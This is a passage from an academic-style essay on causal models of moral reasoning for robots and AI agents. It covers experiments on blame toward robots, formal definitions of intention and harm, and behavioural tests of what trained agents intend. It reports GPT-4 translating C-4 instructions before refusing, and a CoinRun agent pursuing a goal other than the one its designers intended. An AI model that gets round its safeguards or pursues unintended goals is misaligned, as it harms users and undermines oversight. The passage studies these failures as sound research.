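Now suppose that pulling the lever kills both people. There are two sufficient reasons, one for each death. Neither death is necessary for the verdict, because either death alone is enough to forbid the action. Each necessary reason is an either-or statement with one half about each death, such as "the first death is bad or pulling causes the second". No sufficient reason contains both halves, so there are no reasons of the third kind.

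The robot therefore has a concise explanation when an action kills one person but not when it kills two. This is because each of the two deaths is enough to settle the verdict, so the verdict is overdetermined, as the death was in the case of the shot and the poison. Lindner and Möllney suggest using the other two kinds of reason instead. A modeller could also merge the deaths into one variable, *bothDie*, which would restore the concise reason.

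Overdetermination also makes the list of necessary reasons grow quickly. Two deaths produce four reasons, and five deaths would produce 32. Even in the simple trolley case with one person on each track, explaining a verdict of double effect took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer.

Some explanations are also unsuitable for the listener. Someone who has never heard of the do-no-harm principle may ask why causing a death counts against an action. Lindner and Möllney mention Michael Stocker's example of visiting a friend in hospital, where "visiting you does no harm" is a poor reason to give and care for the friend is a good one. A Kantian model could list the friend's happiness as the goal of the visit. But their explanation logic has no terms for moral patients, so it would need extending before the robot could say whom the visit was for.

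### Which dilemmas feel harder

In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017) used causal agency models to predict how difficult people would find different dilemmas. The utilitarian and Pareto principles disagree about the trolley case (a Type 1 dilemma), since only the Pareto principle permits refraining, but they agree about the boat case (a Type 2 dilemma), where the biggest man dies in any case. Kuhnert and colleagues predicted that people would find Type 2 dilemmas easier.

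They recruited 60 people online and showed them three dilemmas in pairs. The third was another Type 1 dilemma, in which doctors can save a woman's unborn triplets only with a treatment that kills her. Participants, who understood that they should aim to save lives, chose the harder decision in each pair and then rated its difficulty on a slider from 0 to 100.

| Pair | Chose the first as harder | Chose the second as harder |
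|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy and trolley | 30 | 30 |
| Pregnancy and boat | 38 | 22 |
| Trolley and boat | 44 | 16 |

Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as the trolley result less than once in a thousand experiments. Kuhnert and colleagues also report the pregnancy result as significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but an exact two-sided test of a 38–22 split gives a p-value of about 0.052. The slider ratings did not differ significantly in any pair. The same team's later abstract, *Causal Structure of Moral Dilemmas Predicts Perceived Difficulty of Making a Decision* (2018), describes the lower ratings for the boat as a tendency.

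The experiment included only one Type 2 dilemma, so something else about the boat story could explain the result. Kuhnert and colleagues had modelled a second such dilemma, about shooting down a hijacked airplane, but did not test it. Three stories are too few to support the later claim by Lindner and colleagues that the two principles disagree in exactly the cases people find difficult.

### Talking to the robot

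In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen (2017) had people talk to IMMANUEL about whether a robot may lie in a case like Mr Smith's. IMMANUEL first expressed uncertainty, then disagreed with whatever the participant thought, and finally asked for a justification. Participants who leaned towards utilitarian judgements were initially more certain of their view than those who leaned towards deontological ones, which rest on duties and rules. This difference had disappeared by the end of the conversation. Both groups included people who defended the lie and people who opposed it. Lindner and colleagues concluded that social robots need finer-grained representations of moral reasons.

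In the next experiment, Wächter and Lindner (2018), in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, 30 students heard IMMANUEL describe four dilemmas that its robot "colleagues" had faced. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot and played pre-recorded speech. Besides the lie to Mr Smith, the stories were:

- **Childcare:** a ten-year-old wants to watch a film that the parent has forbidden.
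- **Shopping:** a robot has orders to give its change to an orphanage, and a cashier hands it 10 euros too much. The cashier will have to make up the loss.
- **Coal mine:** a robot can divert a runaway train, saving four miners and killing one.

Each student first said what the robot should do, then learned what it had done and rated how much blame it deserved. Every student heard all four stories, but the robot's decision varied between students.

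| Robot's decision | Students who preferred it | Median blame | Median blame for the alternative | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to Mr Smith | 16 of 30 | 35 | 10 | 0.042 |
| Allow the film | 2 of 30 | 80 | 0 | below 0.001 |
| Donate the extra money | 3 of 30 | 70 | 0 | below 0.001 |
| Divert the train | 24 of 30 | 30 | 50 | 0.44 |

Only the childcare and shopping differences are firm. The difference for the lie is no longer significant after the standard correction for multiple comparisons, so it is only a tendency. There was no reliable difference for the coal mine, but only about 15 people rated each decision, so the experiment could easily have missed one.

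Wächter and Lindner then added up the median blame for robots following different moral theories. The total was 215 for a utilitarian robot, 60 for a rule-following robot and 40 for a robot that ranks basic values. They suggest that rules or values may suit companion robots better than utilitarianism.

These totals are weak evidence for that advice. Of the utilitarian robot's 215 points, 150 come from allowing the film and donating the money, and a utilitarian need not do either. Wächter and Lindner note that a utilitarian might be indifferent about the money, since the amount is the same whoever has it. If a utilitarian robot gave the money back and obeyed the parent, perhaps to keep families' trust, it would score 65. The value-based robot was bound to get the lowest possible score, because Wächter and Lindner derived its ranking of values from the students' blame ratings and settled the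 remaining ties in favour of the less blamed option.

Another experiment is relevant to the idea that a robot should show hesitation when its principles disagree. In *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Stellmach and Lindner (2018) showed 80 people a video in which IMMANUEL said it would push the man off the footbridge. In one version it spoke firmly, and in the other it paused, looked around and said "hm". Median blame was 4 out of 5 in both groups, and the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.052). Among the 53 people who had never heard of trolley problems, the hesitant robot received more blame, with a median of 5 against 3.5 (p = 0.029). Stellmach and Lindner looked at this subgroup after the main result was not significant, so the finding needs repeating, but it gives some reason to doubt that people will think better of a robot for sounding unsure.

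### Whom people blame when an AI is involved

All these experiments assume that people will treat a robot as something that can intend and be blamed. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, tested this directly. He recruited 399 people online and analysed the answers of the 333 who passed his checks. They read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who thinks the manager is in her office but tells a guest that she is out. Ken was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot that makes its own decisions. In half the stories the manager had in fact gone out, so Ken's statement was accidentally true.

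When the statement was false, 92% said that Ken lied, whether he was human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said the human lied and 64% said the robot did, which is not a significant difference. About three-quarters or more in every group thought Ken intended to deceive, though when the statement was accidentally true, people thought this of the human significantly more often than of the robot. The human and the robot received almost the same blame.

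The participants read in the story what Ken "thinks", even when he is a robot, so they did not have to decide whether a robot can have beliefs. Kneer's result is about how readily people ascribe intentions. To find out whether an AI system has intentions, we would need formal tests of the system itself.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how people divide responsibility between a human and an AI. In their stories, an AI system makes money for a user by hacking bank accounts. About 160 people each read one of three versions and rated both the AI and the user from 0 to 100:

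| Who chooses what | Causal role: AI / user | Blame: AI / user |
|---|---|---|
| User chooses the goal and the means | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 |
| User chooses the goal, AI chooses the means | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 |
| AI chooses the goal and the means | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 |

People's judgements depended heavily on whether the AI chose to hack the banks, but whether it also chose the goal of making money made no significant difference.

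For the case in the first row, participants also estimated how likely the theft would have been without each party, and their answers for the AI and the user did not differ significantly. Yet they rated the user 20 points higher as a cause. A HERA model would count both the instruction and the hacking as but-for causes and could not rank one above the other. Ordinary causal judgements evidently depend on something besides what would have happened otherwise. Carro and Lagnado suspect that it is autonomy, since people may think an AI is less free than a human to refuse an order.

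A third experiment swapped the roles, and its results fit this explanation. When an AI told a human to hack the banks and the human obeyed, participants rated the human as the greater cause. A human who gave the same order to an AI had also received the higher rating. When the AI only told the human to make money and the human chose to hack, the human's causal rating was above 90 and the AI's was below 30.

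In two more experiments, Carro and Lagnado added a company that had neglected the AI's safety, or described the AI as two parts, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. Adding the company lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. Splitting the AI lowered the user's causal rating from 51 to 25 in the version where the AI chose the means, even though the user had given the same instruction. Dividing one variable into two could change HERA's verdict on the footbridge, and people's judgements seem to have a similar weakness.

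### Agent, patient and perceived harm

Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, uses structural equations to describe such judgements. The theory comes from the psychologist Kurt Gray and colleagues. They hold that people understand every moral situation as an intentional agent harming a vulnerable patient. In Varshney's version, the perceived wrongness W of an act is

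- W = k(A × P × H)^α

where A is how intentional the agent seems, P how vulnerable the patient seems, and H how strongly the act seems to cause harm. The weight k is higher for acts that break a taboo, and α reflects how sensitive a community is to wrongdoing. If k and α are both 1, an act with A = 0.9, P = 0.8 and H = 0.5 has a wrongness of 0.36. An observer who thinks the patient is much tougher, with P = 0.2, gets 0.09. On this theory, people who disagree are mostly putting different perceptions into the same formula.

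Like a Kantian causal agency model, this one has an agent, a patient and a causal link between them. But its variables stand for what an observer perceives, and Varshney adds three mental operations that a normal causal model would not contain:

- **Typecasting:** the more people see someone as an agent, the less they see them as able to suffer, and the reverse.
- **Completion:** if the agent or the patient is missing, people supply one. They may blame fate for an illness, or name "society" as the victim of a victimless crime.
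- **Inference from outcomes:** people infer intention from bad results. If a chief executive cares only about profit and knows that a programme will harm the environment, they say that he harmed it intentionally. If the programme will help the environment instead, they say that the help was unintentional.

In the third operation, suffering influences perceived intention. Typecasting links intention back to vulnerability, which affects suffering. The equations therefore form a loop, which causal agency models cannot contain.

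Typecasting also causes a problem in the algebra, because Varshney writes it as A ∝ 1/P, using the same letters as the formula for wrongness. If A is always some constant divided by P, then A × P never changes, and wrongness depends only on H, not on the agent's intention or the patient's vulnerability, which the theory is supposed to be about. The equation makes sense only if it relates two scores for the same individual, so the model needs separate values of A and P for each person.

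Varshney proposes using the theory to guide AI systems, which would assess requests by "the same algorithm humans use", but does not defend it as an account of right and wrong. Such systems would also copy people's errors. For example, the model treats a group of victims as a single patient and divides its vulnerability among the members, which is meant to explain why people care less about each victim as the number grows. A Kantian test checks every patient separately, and it would be a mistake to change it to match people on this point. Varshney also calls the judgement about the chief executive a bias and recommends that AI policies counteract it, so even on Varshney's view an AI system should not copy the whole algorithm.

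### What agreement with people can show

Agreement with people's judgements is the right evidence for a model meant to describe how they judge. Kuhnert and colleagues correctly predicted how people would judge the trolley and boat cases. This suggests that people notice whether a victim would have died anyway, but it does not show that the Pareto principle is correct.

Agreement is weaker evidence for a principle about what is permissible, because most people can be wrong, but it still counts. For example, the objection that Lindner and Bentzen's test forbids an ordinary taxi ride relies on our confidence that a polite, paying passenger does nothing wrong. Such a judgement deserves more weight if it survives reflection and we have no separate reason to distrust it. We have reason to distrust a judgement that changes when someone describes the same AI as two components. Popular judgements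 also matter in practice, because a family is unlikely to keep a robot that it constantly blames.

A modeller can also produce agreement by adjusting the inputs. Consider the shopping robot as a Kantian model, with the orphans' benefit as its goal:

- orphansBenefit := keepMoney
- cashierPays := keepMoney

If the affect relation records only that paying is bad for the cashier and the donation is good for the orphans, Reading 1 permits keeping the money, because the cashier's loss does not help cause the orphans' gain. If we add that keeping the money is itself bad for the cashier, the cashier becomes a means and Reading 1 forbids keeping it. The second model's verdict matches the answer of 27 of the 30 students. But if we added the entry because we already knew their answer, we can't learn anything about the principle from the match. To test it fairly, we would have to fix the rules for filling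 in the model first and then try them on new cases.

People who agree on a verdict may still disagree about the reasons. In the childcare story, 28 of the 30 students wanted the robot to forbid the film, but the group gave 26 different arguments, including the parent's authority, the age rating and the need to protect the child. Lindner and Möllney's method allows a stricter comparison, between the robot's reasons and people's own. Double effect forbids lying to Mr Smith because the lie would use something bad, a false belief, as a means to his health. Some students objected that lying would betray his trust, and others that his health was his own responsibility, but HERA's model of the lie has no variable for either objection.

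## Trained AI agents and where the model's contents would come from

In HERA, a person writes down the agent's goals and which effects are good or bad for whom. The programmer of a robot that follows hand-written plans could supply much of this. Nobody writes down the goals of a trained AI agent, because training only adjusts the system's internal numbers until its behaviour scores well. Such a system is close to the black box that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord thought nobody could verify. Someone would have to find out what it intends and whom its actions help or harm before a program could apply the Kantian test to it.

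### Which effects does an agent intend?

A complete list of an action's effects does not show which of them the agent wanted. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024) gives the example of someone who practises a sport and as a result loses weight, gets fit, lives longer and wins medals. These effects occur together, so we cannot tell which one she trains for by watching her train. But if we barred her from competitions and she trained as much as before, we could conclude that the medals were not her reason.

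Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, guarantee an effect instead of blocking it. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer prefer the action were that outcome going to happen anyway. Their definition assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that we know its utility function and its beliefs about causes. It also needs a reference set, REF(a), of other actions to compare with action a. The agent intends to affect a variable O by doing a if some set of variables O′ that includes O meets two conditions:

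1. EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′ with O′ fixed as under a), where a′ ranges over REF(a).
2. No smaller part of O′ meets condition 1.

EU is expected utility. "Fixed as under a" means that we intervene to give the variables in O′ the values that a would have given them, while the agent does a′ instead.

The light switch with the sleeping roommate shows how this works. Suppose being able to read is worth 10 to the agent, pressing the switch costs 1 in effort, and waking the roommate is worth −2. Pressing then has a utility of 7. The only alternative is not to press:

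| What we guarantee | Utility of not pressing | At least 7? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | no |
| *roommateWakes* | −2 | no |
| *canReadBook* | 10 | yes |
| *lightOn* | 8 | yes |

The agent therefore intends to turn on the light and to be able to read, but does not intend to wake the roommate. Guaranteeing both *roommateWakes* and *canReadBook* would also remove the reason to press, but guaranteeing *canReadBook* alone is enough, so condition 2 excludes the set containing both.

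Larger sets matter when an agent has several reasons to act. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If either were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so neither death passes the test alone. But he would have no reason to plant it if both deaths were guaranteed, so he intends both. If he wanted only Rufus dead, Rufus's death would pass alone and Sibella's would be a side effect.

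### What the agent could have done instead

The choice of reference set can change the answer. Daniel, a philanthropist, gains 1 unit of utility from each school and each clinic he supports, and loses 1 by running any programme. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, for a utility of 8. Programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, for a utility of 6. He chooses programme 1, presumably for the sake of both the schools and the clinics.

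Suppose the reference set includes programme 2. If 5 schools were guaranteed, programme 2 would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so he would switch to it. If 4 clinics were guaranteed, he would stay with programme 1. By the definition, he intends to support only schools. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, guaranteeing the schools gives him 5 and guaranteeing the clinics gives him 4, neither of which is enough to make him switch. Guaranteeing both gives him 9, so he intends both.

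Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the modeller choose the reference set. Doing nothing is often a natural option to include, but they suggest sometimes adding whatever society regards as the moral choice. In their example, someone saves George instead of both Tom and Jim, because saving the two would ruin a new pair of shoes. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, the rescuer intends only to save George. The intention to protect the shoes appears only when the set includes saving Tom and Jim.

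This is reasonable when we judge a person afterwards and already have a view about what they should have done. It is awkward for a program that needs the agent's intentions to work out which actions are permissible. The program could avoid this circularity by putting every available action in the reference set, but then it would make the mistake about Daniel's clinics.

### From intentions to a goal set

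Even with a good reference set, we can't copy the results straight into the goal set of a Kantian causal agency model, because the test finds means as well as ends, as it did with the light. In the example of Bob's flowers, if Celia's happiness is worth 10 to him and the flowers cost him 1, giving them has a utility of 9. If Alice were going to be happy anyway, Celia would be happy too, and Bob would get 10 without buying anything, so he intends Alice's happiness. If we add it to his goals, Alice becomes an end and the Kantian test permits the gift, even though Bob still cares only about Celia.

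The opposite mistake happens with the amputation if we make the loss of the leg a separate variable that causes Bob's survival. The surgeon then intends the loss as a means. If we list it as a goal, one of the surgeon's goals harms Bob, so Bob no longer counts as an end and the test forbids the operation.

Compagno's method of blocking effects can separate ends from means. If Celia were going to stay sad whatever happened, Bob would not buy Alice the flowers, so Alice's happiness was only a means for him. But the method could miss a weak additional reason. If Bob valued Alice's happiness at 0.5, he would still not pay 1 for it alone, but he might give her the flowers if they were free. An observer would need to vary the costs as well as the effects.

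The guarantee test can also overlook an end. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades, which lead to a job. She values each at 10, and studying costs her 1. Guaranteeing the grades is enough to stop her studying, because it also guarantees the job. Guaranteeing only the job is not enough, because she would still want the grades. Under the definition, she therefore does not intend to get the job. If we add a variable for the sense of accomplishment the grades give her, and assign the grades' value to that variable instead, she does intend to get the job.

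How finely we divide the variables also affects which intentions we find in Thomson's looped track case. If "hit by the trolley" and "dead" are separate variables, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit the victim but not to kill him. If they are one variable, the same person intends the death. Using a formula to identify intentions therefore doesn't remove the problem of closeness.

### Testing agents without knowing their utilities

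We usually don't know a trained agent's utility function, which the definition requires. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) revised the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* and then derived a test that uses only behaviour.

Their revision applies the guarantee only in particular circumstances. In one of their examples, a robot surgeon operates on a patient who has a small chance of surviving with surgery and none without it, and the patient dies. The surgery caused the death, but the robot did not intend it. Suppose the operation succeeds in one case in ten, survival is worth 100 and operating reduces utility by 1, so operating has an expected utility of 9. If death were guaranteed in the nine cases where surgery fails, withholding surgery would still be worth 0, so the robot would have no reason to withhold it. If survival were guaranteed in the one case where surgery works, withholding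 surgery would be worth 10, which is more than 9. The robot therefore intends the survival and not the death.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach the same result for a human surgeon by adding that the intended outcome must be the best of those the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues show that this condition fails for an algorithm that recommends videos and gets utility whenever the user keeps watching. Its best outcome is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot influence. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep, whereas under the revised definition it intends the user to watch only where its recommendations determine whether the user does.

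The behavioural test is simpler. We guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. If it does, it intended that outcome, or at least intended it as part of a smallest set of reasons. Ward and colleagues prove that this test gives the same results as their definition if the agent always responds optimally to interventions and changes its behaviour only to gain utility.

They applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still carried on to the end of the level, so collecting the coin was not by itself its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.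 The two agents would have looked alike on the original levels, and a modeller who assumed that both had the designers' goal would have got one agent's goal set wrong.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it gave advice about the aspirin. This suggests that it intended to get the user medical attention. When instructed to make a user say "banana", it stopped trying once the user said the word, but continued if the user said "apple". *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) later used the same definition to build benchmarks of language models' intentions, and concluded that the models can have consistent intentions.

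One result was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the text with explosives until the user mentioned C-4, or that the mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

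A sentence in a prompt is a poor intervention because it changes more than one variable. Telling a language model that the user already knows something also gives it evidence about who the user is and what the text contains. A better experiment would mention C-4 in both versions of the prompt and change only whether the user already knows how to make it.

Some trained agents may not have a causal model to consult. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn which actions bring reward without learning to predict consequences. It starts from a legal definition under which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. An agent rewarded in training for an outcome could arguably want it, but the paper concedes that calling the agent's learned habits beliefs may be too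 loose a use of the word.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls this an open problem and reports that a standard textbook describes trying to define it as "the road to hell". Halpern and Friedenberg returned to the subject in *Intents in Actions* (2025), at a conference on AI and law.

### Harm that the agent foresees but does not want

An agent whose plans harm other people could pass any of these tests by not caring about those people. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) uses an example from Britain's Law Commission in which a man puts a bomb on his own aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want the passengers to die but knows that they almost certainly will. If the payout were guaranteed anyway, he would leave the bomb at home, so he intends the payout. If only the deaths were guaranteed,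 he would still plant the bomb, so by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition he does not intend to kill anyone.

English law can still treat him as a murderer. Juries may find that a defendant intended a death if it was a virtual certainty and the defendant knew it. Ashton turns this "oblique intent" into a definition with a threshold of confidence, C. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if either of these probabilities is greater than C:

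- the probability of the side effect, given the action;
- the probability of the side effect, given the action and the outcome the agent directly intends.

The second condition covers an unreliable bomb. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, the deaths are unlikely. But they are nearly certain if the plan works and the insurer pays, so the bomber obliquely intends them. Neither condition uses the agent's utilities. This makes the definition easier to apply to an AI system, but it also oddly implies that the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping.

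Putting these side effects in the goal set would be a mistake. A bystander who diverts the trolley knows that the person on the side track will almost certainly die. If that death were a goal, the person would be a means but not an end under Reading 1, and the Kantian test would forbid the switch. Reading 1 and Reading 2 would then agree, and the difference between harming someone as a means and as a side effect would disappear.

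Ashton's thresholds are more useful for the affect relation. Lindner and Bentzen limit K to effects the agent knows about, but never say how sure the agent has to be. A threshold would settle this, but it would need to be much lower than virtual certainty, since an agent that ignored a 20% chance of killing someone would be dangerous.

### Replacing the plus and minus signs

Once the agent's foreseen effects are known, the model still needs a plus or minus for each effect on each person. These signs might come from formal definitions of harm and matching definitions of benefit.

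Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparison with a default action. If U is how well off the person is, the harm done by action a compared with default a₀ is:

- max(0, U under a₀ − U under a)

An action harms someone if they would have been better off under the default. When outcomes are uncertain, we average over the possible cases.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead compares the result with a default level of utility. An action harms someone if it causes them to end up below that level. "Causes" here has Halpern's refined meaning, which allows us to hold some variables at their actual values.

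These definitions disagree about a military drone that has to choose between bombing a rebel camp and bombing a refugee camp. The rebels are about to kill all the refugees, but the drone bombs the refugees by mistake. If we compare the bombing with doing nothing, it did the refugees no harm, because the rebels would otherwise have killed them all. The causal definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the rebels did not attack. The refugees would then have lived without the bomb, so the bombing caused their deaths and harmed them, provided the default level is being alive.

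The causal definition gives the more plausible answer here. It would also count the death of the man thrown from the sinking boat as a harm done by the crew, which HERA's but-for test missed. Omissions can also be causes under this definition, so Bob could count as harming Alice by leaving her to drown. Richens and colleagues object that an action can cause someone's utility to be below the default without being a harm. They add that a stricter version of the causal definition is very close to their own in some settings.

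Both definitions depend on the choice of default. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that is about to hit a stationary car. It steers into a safety fence instead, which injures its driver, Bob, but much less severely than the collision would have. He is better off than if the car had done nothing but worse off than if he had arrived safely. Bob says he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him, although he would have been given ten seconds to react and the crash was eight seconds away.

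Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage because it shows what people disagree about. On their account, whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life depends on the right default for him. Describing the disagreement about Bob's suicide in this way is clearer than leaving an entry in K blank, but someone still has to choose a number for the default.

The definitions also assign the minus to the wrong event for the Kantian test. They determine whether an *action* harms a person, and pulling the lever harms person 6. If the pull itself gets a minus, Reading 1 forbids the switch, as before. We could apply the causal definition to each consequence separately, but the trolley's turning onto the side track also causes the death, so it would get a minus too. Since its turning saves the other five, Reading 1 would still forbid the switch.

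A program could use the definitions to decide whether being dead or injured is bad for someone, but it would need a separate rule for giving a variable a positive or negative sign.

### How much can behaviour reveal?

An agent's intentions and foreseen harms depend on its own beliefs about causes, so an observer needs to know those beliefs as well as the real causes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how much an agent's behaviour can reveal about these beliefs. They treat the agent as if it maximised expected utility in an internal causal model. They also assume that this model is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the results of each decision in the environment where we observe the agent.

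Even such a competent agent can be unpredictable elsewhere. In their example, a medical AI decides whether to give a treatment, and the patient's blood pressure also affects recovery. They construct two causal models that agree exactly about how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery occurs, with and without the treatment. The models disagree about patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure:

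| Internal model | Recovery with the treatment | Recovery without it | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 20% | treat |
| Second | 40% | 80% | do not treat |

An observer could not work out which model the AI has from any amount of data from the original patients. In other cases, observers can rule out some decisions, especially if the new conditions were already common in the original environment. Observing the agent in several environments also helps. But if the agent learns that something has changed but not how, observers cannot rule out any decision.

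This is consistent with Ward and colleagues' result that behaviour can reveal intentions. They assume that we can see how the agent responds to any intervention we choose, whereas Bellot and colleagues ask what follows from a limited set of observations. Researchers can put the coin anywhere in a video game, for example, but they can't intervene as freely on hospital patients.

Beliefs about harm are harder to infer, because harm compares what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person otherwise. Suppose an AI gives a treatment after which 60% of patients recover, and 50% would recover under the default. The AI knows both figures. It might believe that the treatment helps one patient in ten and makes nobody worse off. It might equally believe that 40% of patients fail to recover because of the treatment, while half of all patients recover only because of it. In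 general, if the recovery rates are p under the decision and p₀ under the default, the share of patients that the agent believes it harms lies between these limits:

- at least max(0, p₀ − p)
- at most min(p₀, 1 − p)

(The published theorem instead gives the limits for the share who would recover under both. The limits above follow from the definition of harm it uses.) More trials of the same kind would not narrow the range, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

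The result is worse for fairness. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair if the agent believes its utility would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. They prove that any behaviour is consistent with the agent believing its decisions are fair, but that behaviour alone can never show that it believes they are even close to fair.

All of this assumes that we know what the agent is trying to maximise. If training has given it some other goal, and we don't know how that goal relates to the one we measure, we can infer nothing from its behaviour about what it will do in new conditions. Bellot and colleagues see these limits as a reason to design AI systems with known world models or to find ways of inferring them. If a Kantian checker uses a model built only from an agent's record, the model may have the wrong equations for the unusual cases that people would want it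 to check.

### Trained agents in trolley worlds

An alternative is to ignore the agent's goals and score what it does. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains 98 small grid worlds based on trolley problems. A simulated robot has to reach a goal square, and on the way it can pull levers or push people. The designer gives it a "morality chain", a list of norms in strict order of priority. Each norm gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent followed it, and the overall score weights higher norms so heavily that a small improvement on one counts for more than any improvement on those below it.

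In one world, five people die if the robot does nothing, three die if it flips a switch, and one dies if it pushes a bystander onto the track. With the weights that Rosen and colleagues use as an example, 200 for the higher norm and 1 for the lower, the scores are:

| Option | Deaths | Avoiding personal harm comes first | Minimising deaths comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
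| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

When avoiding personal harm ranks first, saving two lives improves the score by only 0.002. A score close to 1 may therefore give very little information about the lower-ranked norms.

Rosen and colleagues tested several standard methods of reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward. Agents rewarded only for the task did badly. In the ordinary switch case, with a chain for minimising harm, one scored 0.037, while an agent that acted at random scored 0.297. Adding penalties for breaking the norms raised the trained agent's score to 0.935, and this method did best in every world they report. But in a world that involved self-sacrifice, it scored 0.996 and the random agent scored 0.955, so a high score there is not evidence of moral reasoning.

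The benchmark measures whether an agent's behaviour fits norms that someone else has chosen and ranked, but not why the agent behaves that way. An agent that pulls the lever to save five people therefore gets the same score as one that has just learned to pull levers. Researchers could use the same worlds to help tell the two apart, by stopping the trolley before it reached the five and seeing whether the agent still pulled the lever. If it did, saving the five was not by itself its reason, and a modeller should not list their survival as the agent's only goal.

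### Language models as modellers

A language model could write the causal agency model instead of a person. IMMANUEL's planned design included a component for turning a described situation into such a model, and the HERA file for Bob's suicide has only seven fields. The language model would list the actions, people, causes and goals, and HERA would apply the principle. A person could then read the file and notice that Alice was missing from the list of patients, which would be hard to see from the verdict alone.

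*Principles2Plan* is the nearest system discussed so far, but the success rate reported for its method is for generating code. It doesn't show how often a language model would choose the right variables for a moral dilemma or attach harms to the right ones. Those choices have decided many of the verdicts in the trolley, boat and footbridge cases.

Evidence about language models' own moral verdicts gives some reason for caution. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They changed the descriptions without changing the available actions or the main outcome. One version spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers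 with people close to the agent, such as family. They asked each question 60 times, varying the wording and the order of the answers.

On the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. The changes made nearly all of them more likely to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that followed it more strictly at first shifted about as much as the others. The newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive to the changes than their older ones, so the latest models may shift less.

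People's judgements also shifted in a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. The average change was 12.2 points when the victims were close to the agent, 10.5 when the suffering was vivid and 8.3 when the benefits were explicit. Most of the language models instead shifted most when the benefits were explicit. A model whose judgements matched people's on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift in the same cases as they did.

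Some of these changes may be reasonable. Many people think we owe more to our families than to strangers, and a description that spells out the benefits may draw attention to something relevant. It is harder to defend changing a verdict because the hostages' screams sound more terrified, since the reader already knew they would die.

HERA would not make that mistake if it received the same model each time. We can represent the hostage case like this:

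- leaderDies := kill
- hostagesLive := leaderDies

The leader's death is bad for him and a means to saving the hostages, so the Kantian test forbids the killing under both readings. Vivid language adds no variables to the model, and the test gives family members no special weight, so the verdict is the same in every version.

But the language model might not write the same file each time. It could replace the second equation with *hostagesLive := kill*. The leader's death would then be a side effect, and Reading 1 would permit the killing if K attaches the harm only to his death. A language model that is more willing to approve the killing when the hostages are the agent's family might also be more likely to write this version in that case. A reader who saw only HERA's verdict could not detect this bias, because it would be in the equations. Researchers could test for it by having language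 models write files for every version of each dilemma and counting how often the equations, patients or signs change.

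## What an artificial agent needs in order to make judgements of duty

Suppose a language model fills in a HERA file accurately, the program returns "impermissible", and the robot stops. A person who stopped for the same reason would have made a judgement of duty. Philosophers disagree about whether the machine has made one, partly because the phrase covers several abilities that usually go together in people but can come apart in machines:

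| Ability | What it requires | Does a causal agency model supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a verdict | an output of "permissible", "forbidden" or "obligatory" for each action | yes, once a program checks it against a principle |
| Reasoning from a principle | a principle stated separately from the cases, and steps that lead from it to the verdict | partly: it supplies the facts, and the program supplies the principle and the steps |
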